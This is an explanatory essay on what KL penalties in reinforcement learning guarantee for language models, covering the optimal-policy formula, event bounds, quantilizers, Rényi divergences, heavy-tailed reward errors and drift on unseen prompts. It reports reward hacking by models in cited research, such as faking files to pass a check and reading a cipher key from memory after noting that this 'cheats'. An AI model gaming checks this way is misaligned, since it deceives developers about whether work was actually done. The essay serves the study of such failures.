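# What a KL penalty secures when the reference policy is not human-like

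## What is a KL penalty, and why is it credited with keeping language models in line?

A KL penalty is a term in the reinforcement learning objective that subtracts from a system's score when it behaves differently from a chosen reference. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward signal scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system's policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The reference is a second policy, usually a frozen earlier version of the same model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the two mathematicians who introduced the measure of difference that the penalty uses.

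A penalty is needed because the reward that designers can compute may differ from the one they want. Suppose an agent has to read a folder of invoices and write the amounts into a summary file. Its designers want a summary that comes from the invoices (the true reward), but they can only check whether the finished file matches an expected one (a proxy reward). An agent that finds the expected file on the disk and copies it gets the full proxy reward without opening an invoice. Researchers call this reward hacking.

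In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to operate a computer terminal and caught an attempt on a task much like this one. The model accidentally deleted the original documents, created placeholder files under the same names and wrote the summary by hand. It scored zero, but weak checks are common. An AI judge inspected the 14,601 training tasks the team had generated and marked 76% as having checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 11% as leaking the answer. The team then repaired most of these.

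### The objective in numbers

The standard objective, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it, is

**expected reward − beta × KL(new policy, reference policy)**

Developers choose the value of beta, and a larger beta holds the policy closer to the reference. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the KL penalty to control theory of the mid-2000s and dates its use in language models from 2019.

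The KL divergence itself is an average. For each action, take the logarithm of the new policy's probability divided by the reference policy's, then average over what the new policy does:

**KL(new, reference) = sum over actions of new(a) × ln( new(a) / reference(a) )**

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a reference policy uses an honest method 99% of the time and a shortcut 1% of the time. A new policy that splits evenly between them has a divergence of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01), which is −0.34 + 1.96, or about 1.61 nats. A policy that always takes the shortcut has a divergence of ln(1/0.01), or 4.61 nats.

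Whether 4.61 nats is a lot depends on beta. Say the shortcut earns one more unit of proxy reward than the honest method. At a beta of 0.05, always taking it costs 0.23 units, so it pays easily. At a beta of 0.5 the cost is 2.3 units, and a policy that always takes the shortcut scores worse than one that never does. (The best policy is usually a mixture, and a short formula gives the proportions.)

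The order of the two policies inside the divergence matters a good deal:

| New policy | KL(new, reference) | KL(reference, new) |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0.01 nats | infinite |
| Even split | 1.61 nats | 0.64 nats |
| Always the shortcut | 4.61 nats | infinite |

Developers use the middle column, often called "reverse KL", which averages over what the new policy does. The penalty is therefore small if the new policy becomes narrower than the reference policy by giving up an action, but large if it takes up an action that the reference policy almost never takes. The right-hand column averages over what the reference policy does. Giving up even the shortcut then makes the penalty infinite, because the reference policy occasionally takes it.

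### Where the reference policy comes from

Developers of language models usually build the reference policy in two stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to predict the text of examples in which an assistant answers requests well. The reference policy for the reinforcement learning that follows is most often a frozen copy of this fine-tuned model, though Lambert notes in *Regularization*, a chapter of an online book on training language models, that it can also be a model from earlier reinforcement learning. Staying close to the reference therefore usually means staying close to a model that imitates people.

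The penalty has a good reputation because a reference policy that imitates people gives a tiny probability to text no person would write, so a model that produces such text is penalised heavily. Lambert describes what models produce when optimisation goes too far, including repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that ends in an extremely wrong answer. Developers seem to have adopted the penalty mainly to stop this kind of output, and any effect on bizarre plans was an added benefit.

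In recent models, the reference policy imitates other models as well as people, because some of its fine-tuning data is machine-generated. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, earlier Kimi models and in-house expert models generated the candidate answers for supervised fine-tuning, with human annotation and several rounds of checking. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on another Chinese model, describes using reinforcement learning to improve the fine-tuning data. Its developers also put answers by human experts back into a later stage, because optimising on purely model-generated responses led to a verbose, formulaic style.

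### What developers do now

Lambert reports that, as of 2026, most training on human preferences still uses the penalty. The reward in such training comes from a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer, and a policy can find and exploit that network's mistakes. In *Lecture 10*, a 2026 talk on current practice, Lambert says that developers of reasoning models, which are trained on problems with checkable answers, often dropped the penalty to improve learning, and that checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned ones. The claim about checkable rewards is plausible for a mathematics problem with one right answer, but it is less reassuring for terminal tasks, since many of the checks that Ivison and colleagues generated were too weak before repair.

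Models that use tools have also mostly been trained without the penalty. The GLM-5 developers removed the KL term from their reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". Ivison and colleagues found that their runs often collapsed after about 300 training steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but gave lower reward than training without one, so they set beta to zero.

The Kimi models are harder to classify. Lambert lists them as having no KL penalty and no reference policy, which is right if the reference has to be fixed. But the objective in *Kimi K2.5* still subtracts a penalty for moving away from the previous policy, which generated the current batch of answers. This penalty is the squared log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, a quantity related to the KL divergence. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that objectives of this type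 can reach near-optimal reward. The proof relies on resetting the reference each round. Such a scheme still penalises fast movement, but it has no fixed point from which to measure the total distance moved.

Much of the remaining effort goes into a different kind of drift, between the software that generates a model's answers and the software that trains it. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and over long sessions with tools these mismatches can ruin a training run. Ivison and colleagues saw instability grow after ten turns of interaction but found none in pilot runs with fewer than five. The GLM-5 developers handle the problem by ignoring any token on which the two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. Such measures keep training stable but do not tie the model to human-like behaviour.

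Even without the penalty, a model tends to stay near its starting point, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces in its own attempts. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to arrive at ones close in KL divergence to the original. However, nobody sets the strength of this tendency. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that when beta is zero, the objective no longer refers to the base model.

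The last stage of GLM-5's training pulls the model towards the final checkpoints of its own earlier stages, to recover skills that later training had eroded. The training signal at each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the earlier checkpoint's probability to the current model's. On average, this is the negative of the KL divergence. Two of the stages that supply checkpoints use reinforcement learning, so a current model is already being trained towards references that were not trained only to imitate people.

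### How much work does closeness do?

*How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base model*, a question on the forum LessWrong, asks how much safety a KL penalty provides. It starts from an old thought experiment in which your mother is inside a burning building and you own a device that makes the outcomes you choose more likely. You ask it to get her out. The gas main explodes and throws her body out of the building, which satisfies the request as you worded it.

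The questioner observes that failures of this type seemed very common in the game-playing systems of the 2010s and seem pretty uncommon in language models. The cause might be scale, training to imitate humans, or the objectives used in modern reinforcement learning. The questioner reviews objectives from 1992 to 2024 and finds a trend towards limiting how much each update changes the probabilities of actions. Suppose a model has learned that carrying grandma out through the front door is good and that leaving her inside is bad. It should not blow up the building, even if it expects a high reward for doing so, unless similar strategies have worked for it before.

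The questioner cautions that a lower propensity is not zero, and that the distribution of outcomes is what should be held steady, whereas these methods hold steady the distribution of actions. The argument also doesn't fully match the title, which is about distance from a known good base. Most of the algorithms in the survey instead limit distance from the latest policy, and many small updates can add up to a large change.

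A more sceptical reply in the same thread argues that the KL term works mostly at the level of sentences. It keeps the model from producing gibberish but does little to regulate long-term plans, so a model can still write "long beautiful paragraphs" whose natural conclusion is to hack the reward.

The reply offers this only as an intuition, but the arithmetic supports it. For a piece of text, the KL divergence is the sum of the contributions of its tokens. Gibberish is improbable at every token, so 500 tokens of it at 5 nats each add up to 2,500 nats. A plan can depend on a single improbable choice. If the reference policy would take the shortcut once in a hundred attempts, taking it every time adds 4.6 nats, and the model can then carry it out in 500 ordinary tokens that add nothing more. The penalty works better against the exploding building, since an imitator of people would hardly ever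 begin such a plan. But the penalty grows only logarithmically as the plan becomes less likely under the reference policy. Making certain a plan that the reference policy would choose once in a billion attempts adds 20.7 nats, which at a beta of 0.05 is a penalty of about one unit of reward. If success on the task earns one unit, the penalty roughly cancels the gain.

Ivison and colleagues give an example of fluent hacking. Their model was supposed to attack a cipher but instead read the secret key from the program's memory. It wrote that its solution "cheats" and that it needed to fix this, then argued that the task did not prohibit reading the key, and submitted the answer. The training used no KL penalty, so the example doesn't test the penalty's effect, but it does show that readable, even candid, reasoning can lead to a hack.

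*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical paper on training with faulty checks, states this limitation more precisely. The penalty limits how much the policy changes, but not the direction of the change. It keeps hacking rare only if the limit is small and hacking is already rare in the reference policy. The hope in the LessWrong question therefore depends heavily on the reference being "known good", and many policies that could serve as a reference are not. A random policy, such as an untrained network produces, has no preference for the intended way of doing a task over a harmful one. A policy produced by earlier reinforcement learning may routinely take shortcuts, and staying close to it would preserve them. A self-play policy, which an agent learns by playing against or with copies of itself, can be extremely skilled without ever having observed human behavior.

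## What does the penalty guarantee, whatever the reference policy is?

The policy that scores best under a KL penalty multiplies the reference policy's probability for each outcome by a factor that grows with the outcome's reward. The penalty's guarantees follow from this formula or from the definition of KL divergence, and they hold for any reference policy.

### The optimal policy

Write y for a complete outcome, such as a whole answer to a prompt. Let r(y) be its reward, ref(y) its probability under the reference policy and new(y) its probability under the new one. In this notation, the objective given earlier is

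**sum over y of new(y) × r(y) − beta × sum over y of new(y) × ln( new(y) / ref(y) )**

and the probabilities new(y) have to add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier, the usual tool for maximising under a constraint. The method adds a term λ × (sum of new(y) − 1) to the objective and sets the derivative with respect to each new(y) to zero:

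**r(y) − beta × ( ln( new(y) / ref(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0**

Solving for ln new(y) gives ln ref(y) + r(y)/beta, plus a constant that is the same for every outcome. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product:

**best(y) = ref(y) × exp( r(y)/beta ) / Z**

Z is the sum of ref(y) × exp( r(y)/beta ) over all outcomes. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

The earlier reference policy works honestly 99% of the time and takes a shortcut 1% of the time. If the shortcut again earns one extra unit of reward, then at a beta of 0.5 its odds rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, and the best policy takes it 7% of the time. At a beta of 0.2, the best policy takes the shortcut 60% of the time, and at 0.05 it works honestly about twice in ten million attempts.

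Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, rewrite the objective in a way that shows why this optimum is unique. The objective equals −beta × KL(new, best) up to a constant. A policy's score therefore falls below the maximum in proportion to its divergence from the best policy, which is zero only for the best policy itself. They read the formula for the best policy as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

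They also argue that the KL term, more than the reward, explains why this kind of training works on language models. Without the term, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, and models lose fluency and variety as they approach that policy. The KL term preserves the fluency and variety of the original model. This is a good explanation when the original model is fluent, but Bayes' rule works with any prior, and a poor prior gives a poor posterior unless the evidence is strong enough to correct it.

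### What reweighting leaves alone

An outcome that the reference policy never produces stays impossible, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. This guarantee rarely applies to a language model, whose output layer gives every token at least a tiny probability. It matters more for an agent whose designers have removed an action from the reference policy's options.

More useful is what happens when two outcomes earn the same reward. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a study of reward hacking in image generators, write out the ratio of any two outcomes under the best policy:

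**best(a) / best(b) = ref(a) / ref(b) × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / beta )**

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1, so the odds are the same as under the reference policy at every beta. Strengthening or weakening the penalty therefore doesn't change how likely the honest method is relative to an equally rewarded hack.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) applies this to training in which a program accepts or rejects each answer. For a given prompt, the optimal policy shifts probability towards the accepted answers, but hacks make up the same share of the accepted answers' probability as they do under the reference policy.

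That fraction can be reassuring or alarming, depending on how often the reference policy succeeds honestly. Here are two invented tasks, with beta small enough that the best policy hardly ever fails the check:

| | Honest success | Accepted hack | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, reference policy | 30% | 1% | 69% |
| Easy task, best policy | 97% | 3% | about 0 |
| Hard task, reference policy | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% |
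| Hard task, best policy | 9% | 91% | about 0 |

The reference policy hacks equally often on both tasks, and on each task the best policy keeps the reference policy's ratio of hacks to honest successes. On the hard task, the best policy hacks nine times out of ten because the reference policy hardly ever succeeds honestly. A developer who looks only at how rarely the reference policy hacks would miss this.

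He and colleagues regard the preserved odds as a defect. If two images earn the same reward and the reference policy almost never produces one of them, the best policy will almost never produce it either, even if it is just as good. The same property can protect against hacks, so whether it helps depends on which outcomes the reference policy rarely produces.

All of this describes the optimum, which training may not reach. Li and colleagues point out that a network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so rewarding an answer to one prompt also changes that answer's probability on others. Their experiments on inherited hacks confirm that a hack can then spread or shrink in ways the formula doesn't predict. They also show that plain gradient training without a penalty favours whichever of two equally rewarded answers is already more common, even when each prompt has its own parameters.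 This helps honesty on the easy task above and hurts it on the hard one.

### How much likelier can an outcome become?

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, as when a check gives a pass or a fail. Then exp(r(y)/beta) lies between 1 and exp(1/beta) for every outcome. Z is the average of these values under the reference policy, so it lies in the same range. So no outcome can become more than exp(1/beta) times as likely as it was under the reference policy, or less than exp(−1/beta) times as likely.

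The cap is 7.4 at a beta of 0.5, which is a tight limit, but about 485 million at a beta of 0.05. If the only way to earn the reward is a plan that the reference policy would choose once in a billion attempts, the best policy at the lower beta chooses it about a third of the time.

Rare answers gain much less probability if ordinary behaviour also earns the reward. With a pass-or-fail reward, an accepted answer can become at most 1/s times as likely as it was under the reference policy, where s is that policy's pass rate on the prompt. If the reference policy passes half the time, the once-in-a-billion plan can rise to at most two in a billion, however weak the penalty. So the extreme cases arise on tasks that the reference policy can't do.

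The strength of the penalty depends on beta relative to the scale of the reward. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing beta by ten, so two teams that both report a beta of 0.05 may be using penalties of very different strength.

### A bound on any event

The cap applies only to the optimal policy. A more general bound covers any policy within a given KL divergence of the reference, however training produced it. This bound applies to events. An event is any set of outcomes that share some feature, such as "the agent deletes the user's files" or "the agent cheats on the test". An event's probability is the total probability of all the texts or action sequences in which it happens.

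If the reference policy gives an event probability p, and the new policy is within k nats of the reference policy, then the new policy gives the event a probability of at most

**( k + ln 2 ) / ln( 1/p )**

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, prove this as part of a more general result in statistics, and the proof is short. Throw away every detail of an outcome except whether the event happened. Discarding information can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the KL divergence between the simplified distributions is still at most k. Call the event's new probability P. Its two-outcome divergence is

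**P × ln(P/p) + (1 − P) × ln( (1 − P)/(1 − p) )**

Two terms involve p. The first is P × ln(1/p). The second, (1 − P) × ln(1/(1 − p)), is never negative, so dropping it cannot raise the total. The remaining terms, P × ln P + (1 − P) × ln(1 − P), sum to at least −ln 2, with equality when P is one half. So k is at least P × ln(1/p) − ln 2, and rearranging gives the bound.

Some values show how slowly the protection grows:

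| Probability under the reference policy | KL divergence needed for certainty | Ceiling with 1 nat | Ceiling with 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.69 nats | none | none |
| 0.1 | 2.3 nats | 74% | none |
| 10^-6 | 13.8 nats | 12% | 77% |
| 10^-12 | 27.6 nats | 6% | 39% |
| 10^-100 | 230 nats | 0.7% | 4.6% |

If the reference policy does something once in a trillion attempts, a new policy with a KL budget of 10 nats can still do it in up to 39% of attempts.

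A policy can come close to this bound. One that causes the event 38% of the time, avoids it otherwise, and in both cases follows the reference policy's relative preferences among the remaining details has a divergence from the reference policy of just under 10 nats. The KL budget therefore allows such a policy, though whether training would find it depends on the reward.

The formula's ceiling is too high for very small budgets. When k is zero, the two policies are identical, but for p = 10^-6 the formula still gives a ceiling of 5%. Pinsker's inequality, another standard result, is more useful for such budgets because it limits the change in any event's probability to the square root of k/2. A divergence of 0.0002 nats therefore allows a change of at most one percentage point.

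A KL penalty also implies a limit on the divergence. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the trained policy scores at least as well as the reference policy on the full objective. Its reward can be at most 1 higher than the reference policy's, so beta times its KL divergence is at most 1, and the divergence is at most 1/beta. With a beta of 0.05, the limit is 20 nats, which is enough to make an event certain if the reference policy gives it a probability of about two in a billion.

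The bound also covers agents that act in an uncertain world. When dice, other people or the weather affect the result, their contribution to the probability of a sequence of events is the same under both policies and cancels in the ratio. Only the agent's own choices add to the divergence. These additions accumulate, so an agent that diverges by 0.01 nats at each of a thousand decisions has used the full 10 nats.

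The bound depends on the reference policy only through p, since the developer sets k and ln 2 is a constant. It has no term for people or for safety. If the reference policy makes p large, a penalty of the same strength gives no protection.

The ceiling applies equally to events that developers want. If a reference policy has one chance in a trillion of finding a proof, an agent that stays within 10 nats of it can't have more than a 39% chance either. To be both useful and safe, a penalised agent needs a reference policy that makes success much more likely than harm. If the reference policy makes both unlikely, the agent loses competence, and a developer who weakens the penalty to recover it also loosens the limit on harm.

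### Quantilizers

KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when the probability of one outcome changes greatly. An alternative is to cap the change in each outcome's probability separately. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that does this in *Quantilizers*, a 2016 workshop paper. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, the agent ranks the possible actions by expected usefulness, keeps the top-ranked actions that make up a fraction q of the reference distribution's probability, and picks among them at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

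With q at 0.01, the agent samples from the best 1% of what the reference policy might do. An action in that set becomes 100 times as likely, and everything else becomes impossible. So the expected amount of any harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent followed the reference policy. The designers don't have to know what the harm is or how to measure it, as long as it can't be negative. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are the best agents among those that meet this bound.

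Policies within the same KL budget can differ greatly in safety. A 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence from its reference policy of ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If the reference policy gives an event a probability of one in a million, the quantilizer raises it to at most one in ten thousand, but another policy with the same KL divergence could raise it to about 38%.

The gap arises because a quantilizer spreads its divergence evenly over everything it does, whereas a KL limit lets a policy concentrate almost all of its divergence on one event. Such a policy can behave much like the reference policy 62% of the time and, the other 38%, do something the reference policy does one time in a million.

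A fixed penalty with bounded rewards does better than a budget here. The cap of exp(1/beta) gives the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer with q = exp(−1/beta). At a beta of about 0.22, the cap is 100, and the one-in-a-million event stays at or below one in ten thousand. But some developers adjust beta during training to hit a target KL divergence, which can weaken the protection for each outcome. If only the rare event earns the reward and the target is 4.6 nats, beta has to fall to about 0.075 to reach it, and the event's probability rises to 38%.

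With pass-or-fail rewards there is a further connection. As beta shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches the reference policy restricted to answers that pass. This is a quantilizer whose q is the reference policy's pass rate. (With beta set to exactly zero, every policy that always passes is equally good, and the connection disappears.)

MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers depend strongly on the distribution they start from and behave poorly when decisions repeat. Three successive choices at q = 0.01 can make a particular sequence a million times more likely. Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low value, because the reference policy's expected harm is then already large, and the guarantee only limits how many times larger it can get.

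One of MIRI's arguments for quantilizers also depends on the starting distribution. An agent that aims only for a good enough result might build a second, more ruthless agent to get it. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid doing this if such delegation is very unusual under its starting distribution. That might well be true of a distribution based on human actions, but it need not be true of others.

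### Between KL and quantilizers

KL divergence and the quantilizer's cap belong to one family of measures, named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi. A number called the order, written α, picks out each member:

**D(new, ref) = 1/(α − 1) × ln( sum over y of new(y)^α × ref(y)^(1 − α) )**

As α approaches 1 this becomes the KL divergence. As α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio new(y)/ref(y), which is what a quantilizer limits. At α = 2 it is ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure that averages the squares of the ratios and so punishes large ones much more heavily. Applying the earlier argument about events to orders above 1 gives a ceiling of (p × exp(k)) raised to the power (α − 1)/α. For the one-in-a-million event and an allowance of 4.6 nats, the results are:

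| Order | What the measure limits | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | Average logarithm of the ratio | 38% |
| 2 (chi-squared) | Average square of the ratio | 1% |
| Infinite (quantilizer) | Largest ratio | 0.01% |

At any order above 1, the ceiling falls as a power of p, so making an event a million times rarer in the reference policy lowers the ceiling greatly. At order 1 (KL), it falls only logarithmically. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that the probability of a single rare action can rise to the order of 1/ln(1/p) under a fixed KL budget, but only to the order of the square root of p under a fixed chi-squared budget. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes chi-squared penalties to remedy over-optimisation in training on human preferences.

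The protection soon disappears below order 1. At order 0, the measure depends only on whether the new policy still gives some probability to everything the reference policy does. A comment on *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, a forum essay that places quantilizers in this family, shows that a policy can therefore take the highest-scoring action almost all the time, copy the reference policy the rest of the time, and incur no penalty.

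Higher orders are safer, but the essay uses a Sudoku puzzle to illustrate one reason developers settled on KL. Suppose an AI system can solve Sudoku, but not the way a person does, so its imitation of a human solver usually fails. A quantilizer built on that imitation will usually fail too, unless q is extremely small. A KL penalty lets the system solve the puzzle, but gives little assurance that it will do so in a human way.

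Caution can also limit improvement in success conditioning, in which a model learns to imitate its own successful attempts. Russo's work proves that this method makes the largest (first-order) improvement possible within a certain chi-squared limit. The method can't lower the success rate it is trained on, but it may hardly raise it. For example, if a policy chooses evenly between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round of success conditioning raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is one hundredth of the available gain.

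### When errors in the reward are extreme

The exp(1/beta) cap assumed bounded rewards. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) drops that assumption. It treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and examines how often the error is very large.

What the penalty guarantees depends on the tail of the distribution. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks at least exponentially as t grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial returns, the chance shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

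Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies get arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. These policies produce outcomes with enormous errors, but very rarely. Suppose the reference policy's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, so its chance of a reward above one million is 10^-18. A new policy that reaches such rewards once in 100,000 attempts gains at least 10 units of reward on average. Its KL divergence is about 10^-5 × ln(10^13), or 0.0003 nats. Raising the threshold to one billion and lowering the frequency to one in 100 million gives the same gain with a KL divergence of less than a millionth of a nat.

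Here Z is infinite at every beta, so the formula for the best policy is undefined. The penalty grows too slowly to stop the proxy reward from rising without limit. But the event bound still holds, so extreme outcomes stay rare. "Catastrophic" in this theorem means that the true reward ends up no better than the reference policy's, and all the apparent progress comes from errors in the proxy reward. It doesn't mean that the policy usually does harm, although one extreme outcome in 100,000 could matter a great deal if it is destructive.

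Quantilizers have the same problem. Kwa and colleagues also analyse agents that, like quantilizers, pick at random among outcomes whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to where it started. They also note that applying KL divergence to the situations an agent visits, instead of to its actions, doesn't help.

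Kwa and colleagues gathered fairly reassuring evidence from real reward models. Using two open reward models in total, they scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. They then searched for strings that would fool one of the reward models. A policy that used the best string they found 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by more than 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 units of reward. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so it can't rule out something worse.

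The problem can't arise when the reward is bounded, as it is in any pass-or-fail test. But bounding the reward is sometimes a mistake. An agent that trades shares needs to care about enormous losses, and a clipped reward gives it no reason to. Policies other than those in the theorem can also score well. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training against a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, which may raise the true reward as well.

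For light-tailed errors, they prove that weakening the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit, provided the error is independent of the true reward and the true reward has no upper limit. The independence condition is hard to meet. They give an example in which the true reward follows a bell curve and only mediocre answers have errors in their scores. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, yet selecting hard for high scores selects mediocre answers whose errors happened to raise their scores. They use this kind of dependence to explain experiments in which true performance declined even though the reward models they measured appear light-tailed. They conclude that KL regularisation alone can't explain why training on imperfect human-preference rewards has worked as well as it has.

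### Prompts outside the training set

Every bound so far assumes the KL divergence is known. In practice, developers measure it on training prompts, which differ from the prompts users type.

By Pinsker's inequality, a small KL divergence limits how far the rate of unsafe answers can move, but only for prompts and instructions like those on which the divergence was measured. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, where they tried to make a small reasoning model safer. One of their methods was reinforcement learning with a KL penalty towards the starting model. They gave the model an instruction to refuse harmful requests when training it but not when testing it, because users of an open model may not supply one. A small divergence measured with the safety instruction therefore gives no bound for plain chat.

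Some changes to a network's parameters barely affect its answers to the training prompts, so they add little to the penalty, however much they change its answers elsewhere. In the extreme case, a model could match the reference policy exactly on every training prompt, incur no penalty, and behave in any way on other prompts.

The results are compatible with drift of this kind. The logged divergence stayed below about 0.0019 nats. On 200 new prompts without the safety instruction, the rate of unsafe answers went from 15.4% to 15.3%, so the training had no detectable benefit. On 200 mathematics problems outside the safety training, the number of correct answers fell from 186 to 176. The model also left 49 problems without a final answer, compared with 23 to 26 for the other versions tested. The drop in correct answers is of borderline statistical significance and comes from a single training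 run, so it is only weak evidence.

The logged figure is also less comforting than it looks, because it is an average per token. Answers in that run were around 750 tokens long, and 0.0019 nats at each token would come to about 1.4 nats for a whole answer. Pinsker's inequality then allows the unsafe rate to change by more than 80 percentage points, even on the training prompts. (Latif and colleagues add that the logged number isn't an unbiased estimate of the divergence, because they sampled answers at a different temperature from the one used to calculate it.)

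The paper's preferred method penalises movement in the network's parameters, so the penalty doesn't depend on a choice of prompts. It reduced the unsafe rate to 9.9%. But turning a limit on parameter movement into a limit on behaviour requires knowing how sensitive the behaviour is to the parameters, and the paper doesn't estimate this.

Averaging over prompts causes a related problem within the training set. A mean divergence of 0.01 nats per answer may come from a model that has changed slightly on every prompt, or from one that is identical to the reference policy on 999 prompts in a thousand and 10 nats away on the last. On that last prompt, an event with a probability of one in a trillion under the reference policy could happen in 39% of attempts.

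## What does the penalty secure when the reference policy is random or untrained?

The simplest reference policy gives every action the same probability. A KL penalty towards it rewards randomness, whatever the random actions do. Researchers in robotics and simulated control widely use this penalty, which they call entropy regularisation.

### From KL penalty to entropy bonus

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its choices. It is the average of ln(1/new(a)) over what the policy does. A policy that always takes the same action has an entropy of zero, and one that chooses evenly among n actions has the maximum, ln n. Putting ref(a) = 1/n into the definition of KL divergence gives

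**KL(new, uniform) = sum over actions of new(a) × ln( n × new(a) ) = ln n − entropy(new)**

With four actions, an agent that always takes the same action has a KL divergence of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, from the uniform policy, whichever action it takes. An agent that splits evenly between two actions has a divergence of 0.69 nats, whichever two they are, and one that chooses uniformly at random has a divergence of zero.

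Since ln n doesn't depend on the policy, subtracting beta times the KL divergence has the same effect as adding beta times the entropy, as *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017) points out. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the result the maximum-entropy reinforcement learning objective. The best-known algorithm for optimizing it is soft actor-critic (SAC). Papers in this field usually call beta the temperature.

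An entropy bonus and a KL penalty can have different effects when the agent's behaviour determines how long an episode lasts. With a fixed set of actions, an entropy bonus is never negative, so an agent that dies early loses future bonuses. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, note that this loss acts as a further penalty for failing. A KL penalty doesn't discourage failure in this way, because it is never negative either and an agent that dies early escapes future penalties.

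### What does an untrained network do?

When the reference policy is an untrained network, its behaviour depends on how its designers set the initial weights. Untrained language models are usually close to uniform, meaning they give every token nearly the same probability. The last layer gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. According to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026), if the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the model's expected prediction loss is about ln V + s²/2, where V is the number of tokens. A uniform policy has a loss of ln V, so the untrained model's expected loss is higher by about s²/2. Some designers start the last layer at zero, which makes the policy exactly uniform.

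*Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) reports that, at its first training checkpoint, a 125-million-parameter model's predictions had 98.3% of the maximum entropy for a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, or about 0.15 nats per token from uniform. Such a model has not yet learned which words are common. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) looked for word frequencies in the output layer of the Pythia models, using published checkpoints from throughout training. They found almost no trace at the start and a clear one within a few thousand steps.

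An untrained model can often rank the same token first and still be close to uniform, because in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the top-ranked one can have a probability barely above one in 50,000. The extreme preferences that Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) report in *Transformers Are Born Biased* may therefore be compatible with a near-uniform distribution. They fed random text to untrained models, and in one with 1.2 billion parameters, a single token ranked first on 10.2% of the longest inputs. A different random seed produced a different favourite. Such a preference would matter much more to a developer who always took the top-ranked token than to one who sampled.

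Other kinds of network can start far from uniform. *Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) proves that an untrained classifier can put every input in the same class, depending on its architecture and data preparation. In simulated robotics, *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020) finds that SAC's first actions are close to uniform, while those of another algorithm, TD3, depend heavily on the initialisation scheme.

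Designers sometimes choose a non-uniform initial policy. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) recommends making the last layer's weights 100 times smaller, so that the first actions cluster around zero whatever the agent observes. Smaller last-layer weights alone improved performance on a simulated humanoid by 66%. A KL penalty towards such a policy would favour actions near zero. That might be a sensible precaution for a robot arm at rest, but a bad one for a drone if zero meant no thrust.

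### One choice at the edge of a cliff

Suppose a robot has four possible moves. One steps off a cliff, and the other three are safe and earn nothing. The uniform reference policy gives all four the same weight, so under the formula for the best policy each move's probability is proportional to exp(reward/beta). If the reward charges 1 for falling, the robot falls with probability

**exp(−1/beta) / ( 3 + exp(−1/beta) )**

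Here are the results for three rewards:

| Beta | Reward charges 1 for falling | Reward ignores falling | Reward pays 1 for falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0015% | 25% | 99.99% |
| 1 | 10.9% | 25% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 23.2% | 25% | 26.9% |

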